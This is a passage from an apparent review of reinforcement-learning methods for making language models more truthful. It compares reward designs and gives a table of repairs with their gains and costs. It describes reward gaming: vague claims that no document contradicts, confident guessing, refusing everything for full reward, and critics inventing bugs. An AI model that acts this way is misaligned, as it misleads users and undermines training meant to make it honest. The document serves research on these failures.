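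The paper also compares this all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of true claims. In this comparison, the all-or-nothing reward lowered the error rate from 76.2% to 45.8%, while the share-based reward lowered it to 51.7%. The share-based reward also reduced the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. Training for accuracy can therefore reduce chat quality a lot or very little, depending on what is rewarded.

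An all-or-nothing reward has weaknesses too. An invented claim earns full reward if none of the retrieved pages contradicts it, so a policy could learn to make obscure or vague claims. If every answer to a difficult question contains at least one error, they all score 0, and GRPO has no better answer to learn from.

Checking claims is also slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured two common methods that split an answer into claims and search for evidence on each. Run one step at a time, one method took 198 seconds and about 52 searches to compute a reward, and the other took 235 seconds and about 33 searches. The paper's own reward combines a checklist prepared in advance, a simple kind of rubric, with a model trained to score truthfulness. Computing it took 57 seconds and no searches, after 20 hours of preparation. A rubric like this can catch an error only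 if it covers the fact in question. A rubric that rewards "a clear and thorough explanation" would favor the long sunlight answer, as raters do.

### Rewards with an answer key

When a question has a known answer, a verifiable reward can replace the reward model. Wen and colleagues included a control run that rewarded true correctness. The run is strong evidence that the choice of reward matters, but it doesn't show that training on checkable problems makes a model more truthful elsewhere.

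*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) suggests that it may do the opposite. The paper compared reasoning models with similar models without large-scale reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models gave untruthful answers or made false judgments much more often on three hallucination tests. The paper attributes this to rewards that depend only on the final outcome. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models in each pair differed in other ways and several of the reasoning models were only trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of their own. The models tested are also now well behind the best ones.

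Such a reward could cause the problem by encouraging guesses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess that is right 20% of the time earns 0.2 on average, so guessing always earns more on average than admitting ignorance. If the policy carries that habit over to ordinary questions, it will state its guesses as facts.

The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* encourages the model to decline to answer, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns 1. On short factual questions, where the instructions allowed the model to say it didn't know, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the researchers told the model to give its best guess, it was about as accurate as before, so it had mostly learned when not to answer. A policy could earn full reward by never answering. The KL penalty discourages this, because the original model rarely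 declined to answer. The researchers also stopped training if general performance dropped too far.

### Gains and costs

The gains in the table can't be ranked by size, because some studies measured raters or reward models and others measured trained policies. The studies of marked errors, PPO-M, the length penalty and the last two repairs measured the accuracy of the trained policy's answers.

| Repair | Cause addressed | Measured gain | Cost | Remaining failure |
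|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in sentences | Labels that don't identify errors | Flagged sentences: 18.4%, against 21.9% with preferences | About six minutes per question, the same as preferences | Accuracy suffers if other rewards outweigh it |
| AI critics | Errors raters miss | Serious problems found in 24% of criticized "flawless" answers, against 6% in a check without critiques | Training a critic and reviewing its critiques | Invented bugs |
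| Quotations for raters | Raters' lack of evidence | Accuracy up from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right | A search for each claim | No benefit once raters had practice |
| Iterated online training | Coverage gap | Raters preferred the policy, with equal data | New labels in every round | Few plain, correct answers |
| PPO-M | Confidence as a shortcut | TruthfulQA calibration gap down from 54.8 to 39.9 points | Further training on about 30,000 pairs | Little change in accuracy |
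| Length penalty | Length as a shortcut | Answers 17% shorter | Almost none | TriviaQA accuracy down from 56% to 41% |
| Reward for accurate critiques | Weak error detection | Wrong steps caught: up from 31.6% to 57.3% | Extra training and written critiques | More than 40% of wrong steps missed |
| All-or-nothing check against documents | Missing facts | Incorrect claims down from 61.9% to 37.5% | Retrieval and a large model to check every answer | False claims that no document contradicts |
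| Answer key | Reliance on learned preferences | More correct answers on the trained task | Questions with known answers | Confident guessing |
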